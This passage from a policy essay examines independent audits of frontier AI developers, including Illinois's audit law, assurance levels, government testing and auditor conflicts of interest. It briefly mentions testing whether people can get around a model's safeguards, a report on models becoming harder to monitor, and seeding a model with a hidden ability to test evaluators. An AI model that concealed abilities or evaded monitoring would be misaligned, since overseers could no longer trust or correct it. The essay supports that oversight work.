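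Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry that evaluators who work inside a company will come to ask the questions that interest the company, on its terms. This is a reason to prevent the company from ending the arrangement when it dislikes a report, but not a good reason to reject the arrangement, because employee-like access is probably the only practical way to check how a company uses its unreleased models.

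### What an Illinois auditor will examine

An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised and what the law requires. The evidence is mostly documents, such as test records, release decisions and emails about a safety warning, together with interviews. An external evaluator tests the model itself. The two are likely to notice different problems:

| Problem | External evaluator | Auditor |
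|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test it had promised | Probably wouldn't know | Should notice that the records are missing |
| The company ran the test, but it was too easy | Could run a harder one | Might miss it if the framework allows easy tests |
| Managers ignored a warning from safety staff | Probably wouldn't know | Could find it in records or interviews |
| A filter fails when an attacker rewords a request | Could find it by trying | Would normally rely on the company's own tests |

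Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

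The auditor's signed report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any important failures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

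The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in another section, so an auditor would check whether the company followed its own incident response plan, but might not have to check whether it told the state about an incident within 72 hours. This omission is strange, since company records would be one of the best ways to discover an unreported incident.

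### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits of the same company can both find no problems and still deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear. They use "audit" broadly to include testing models as well as checking records.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
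| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Test logs, safety documents and staff across the company | Undisclosed models and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, and any record or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
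| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | New methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company tells its auditors that it tested its latest model's hacking ability and found the model safe to release. At level 1, the auditors could run their own standard hacking tests, but they would largely take the company's word that customers get the same version. At level 2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the versions match. At level 3, they could find out whether the company also had a more dangerous model that it used only internally. At level 4, they should be able to detect a fairly small training run that the company had deliberately hidden.

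The higher levels matter because a favourable finding about one model can mislead people about the company as a whole. A developer may have dozens of versions, including experimental ones and ones with special settings for particular customers, and the audited version might be the safest. That version can also become riskier a week after the audit if the company connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

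In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest anyone had achieved. They recommended that every frontier developer have at least a level 1 audit, and that the leading companies soon move up to level 2. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. METR's work at Anthropic went further than level 1 in examining internal systems, but it lasted only three weeks, and a level 2 audit takes months.

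The Illinois law doesn't specify a level of assurance. One auditor might spend three weeks reading documents and another might spend six months repeating tests, and both could report that the company had substantially complied. Readers would have to compare the methods sections to see the difference. Cost is a weak excuse for the shorter audit, since even a $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of it.

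### Government testers

The European Commission can demand access to a model, but the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no legal right to test one. They depend on agreements with developers, which have sometimes given them better access than private evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues report that a few companies have let government testers see a model's written reasoning and internal documentation.

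In November 2024, the two institutes published a joint report on tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and whether people could get around its safeguards.

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Executive Gov, a news site about the US government. Testers from several agencies take part, and they can do some of the work in classified settings. This gives the center an advantage over private evaluators, because officials can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks.

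The public learns little from this testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for records.

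The UK institute still publishes research, such as its December report on models becoming harder to monitor. If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tests a politically favoured company as thoroughly as one that has criticised the president.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations, with governments setting the rules and punishing negligent auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should control all AI oversight. The argument is sensible, and CAISI's situation supports it. But several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business if governments took the advice.

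### Who pays, and who chooses

Developers usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

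Illinois prohibits a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay from depending on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. A small firm that audits three developers for $1 million each could lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Brundage and colleagues link the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Specialist AI auditors will find this dependence hard to avoid because there are so few frontier developers.

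A large consulting firm could afford to lose a $1 million audit, but it might hope to sell the same developer much more valuable services. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, so that evaluators can't earn money from fixing the problems they find. The Illinois law's audit rules don't expressly include such a ban.

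The most ambitious proposal, from Kalkar and colleagues, would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. The law would require developers to pay into a common fund, with fees that vary by company. An independent administrator would then choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

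The proposed fund is modeled on the fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because those fees pay for the board's supervision, while companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A fund that assigned AI evaluators would go further than that. It would also need an administrator who knew the subject well enough to tell a strong evaluator from a cheap one. The fund still seems the best answer to the problem of repeat business, but a legislature could start with a smaller step, such as requiring developers to change auditors every few years.

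Evaluators can have conflicts of interest that don't involve fees. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small field in which evaluators and developers' staff often know one another and think alike about the risks. They recommend that people not evaluate a developer if they or their close relatives own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These measures would do little about shared assumptions, which a developer could address by using evaluators from different backgrounds, such as a hospital infection specialist alongside a machine-learning researcher.

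### Too few evaluators

Both the EU's requirement and the Illinois audits depend on qualified organisations being available. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, and that no institution yet accredits or certifies AI evaluators. Demand could rise quickly under the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

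States have begun to officially recognise evaluators. In September, California passed a law that lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require developers to use these verifiers. Another California law requires AI auditors to register by 2029, and Connecticut has approved a trial with up to five verification bodies.

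An evaluator's certificate is useful only if the evaluator can do the work. To check this, Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which test their analysts on samples whose answers the testers already know. An evaluator might receive a model with a deliberately hidden ability and have to find it. Ideally, the evaluator would not know which job is the test, since people may take more care when they know someone is checking.

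Raising standards too quickly would worsen the shortage of evaluators and could let more companies use the Code's exception for those that can't find one. A practical compromise is to license organisations for specific kinds of work, so that a good biosecurity group doesn't also need hacking experts. Several groups could then share a large assessment, with one of them responsible for the result.

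### Leaks and suppressed findings

An evaluator with deep access might see a model's weights, an unreleased product or a working method for defeating its safeguards. A leak could harm the public as well as the company. Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk because the information can stay there. Another approach is a secure computing environment in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test questions. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK institute had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

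Developers can also use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and the body overseeing evaluators, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. A legal right for evaluators to publish critical findings would be a stronger protection, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it among existing proposals. That right would need an exception for details that attackers could use, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exception applied.

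Illinois lets the developer decide what to redact, within limits set by law. State officials can ask for the audit report, but the law gives them a clear right only to a redacted version. An official who doubted a redaction might therefore have to go to court to see the redacted material.

### Short testing windows

A short deadline affects which tests evaluators choose as well as how many they run. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, evaluators who depend on developers may favour quick, numerical methods over slower investigations of how people and models interact. For example, a benchmark takes a day to run, whereas learning how a criminal group might use the model could take weeks.

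If a company releases a new model every two months, a yearly audit has to cover about six releases, and customers may have stopped using the first model before the auditor examines it. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review management and security once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use automatic monitoring to detect changes to a model's behaviour or settings. Embedded evaluators could do much of this without negotiating access again for every release.

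### What counts as a pass?

The Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI. The law also doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose a company keeps 38 of the 40 promises in its framework, but holds a staff training course late and skips a biological weapons test. An auditor who counted promises would pass the company for keeping 95% of them, while one who considered the possible harm probably wouldn't.

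For many risks, no one has shown that a model's score on a particular test predicts real harm. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a standards body to set minimum requirements now and add more as researchers validate the methods. Evaluators could also find the evidence insufficient, so a developer couldn't get a better result by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refused access without a good reason.

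Someone would also have to check the auditors. Both papers propose an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their status if the work was poor. This would discourage lenient audits, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator can report that a model helps novices with 30% more of the steps in a dangerous procedure, but has no special authority to decide whether the public should accept that risk. Kalkar and colleagues would let lawmakers decide which risks justify intervention.
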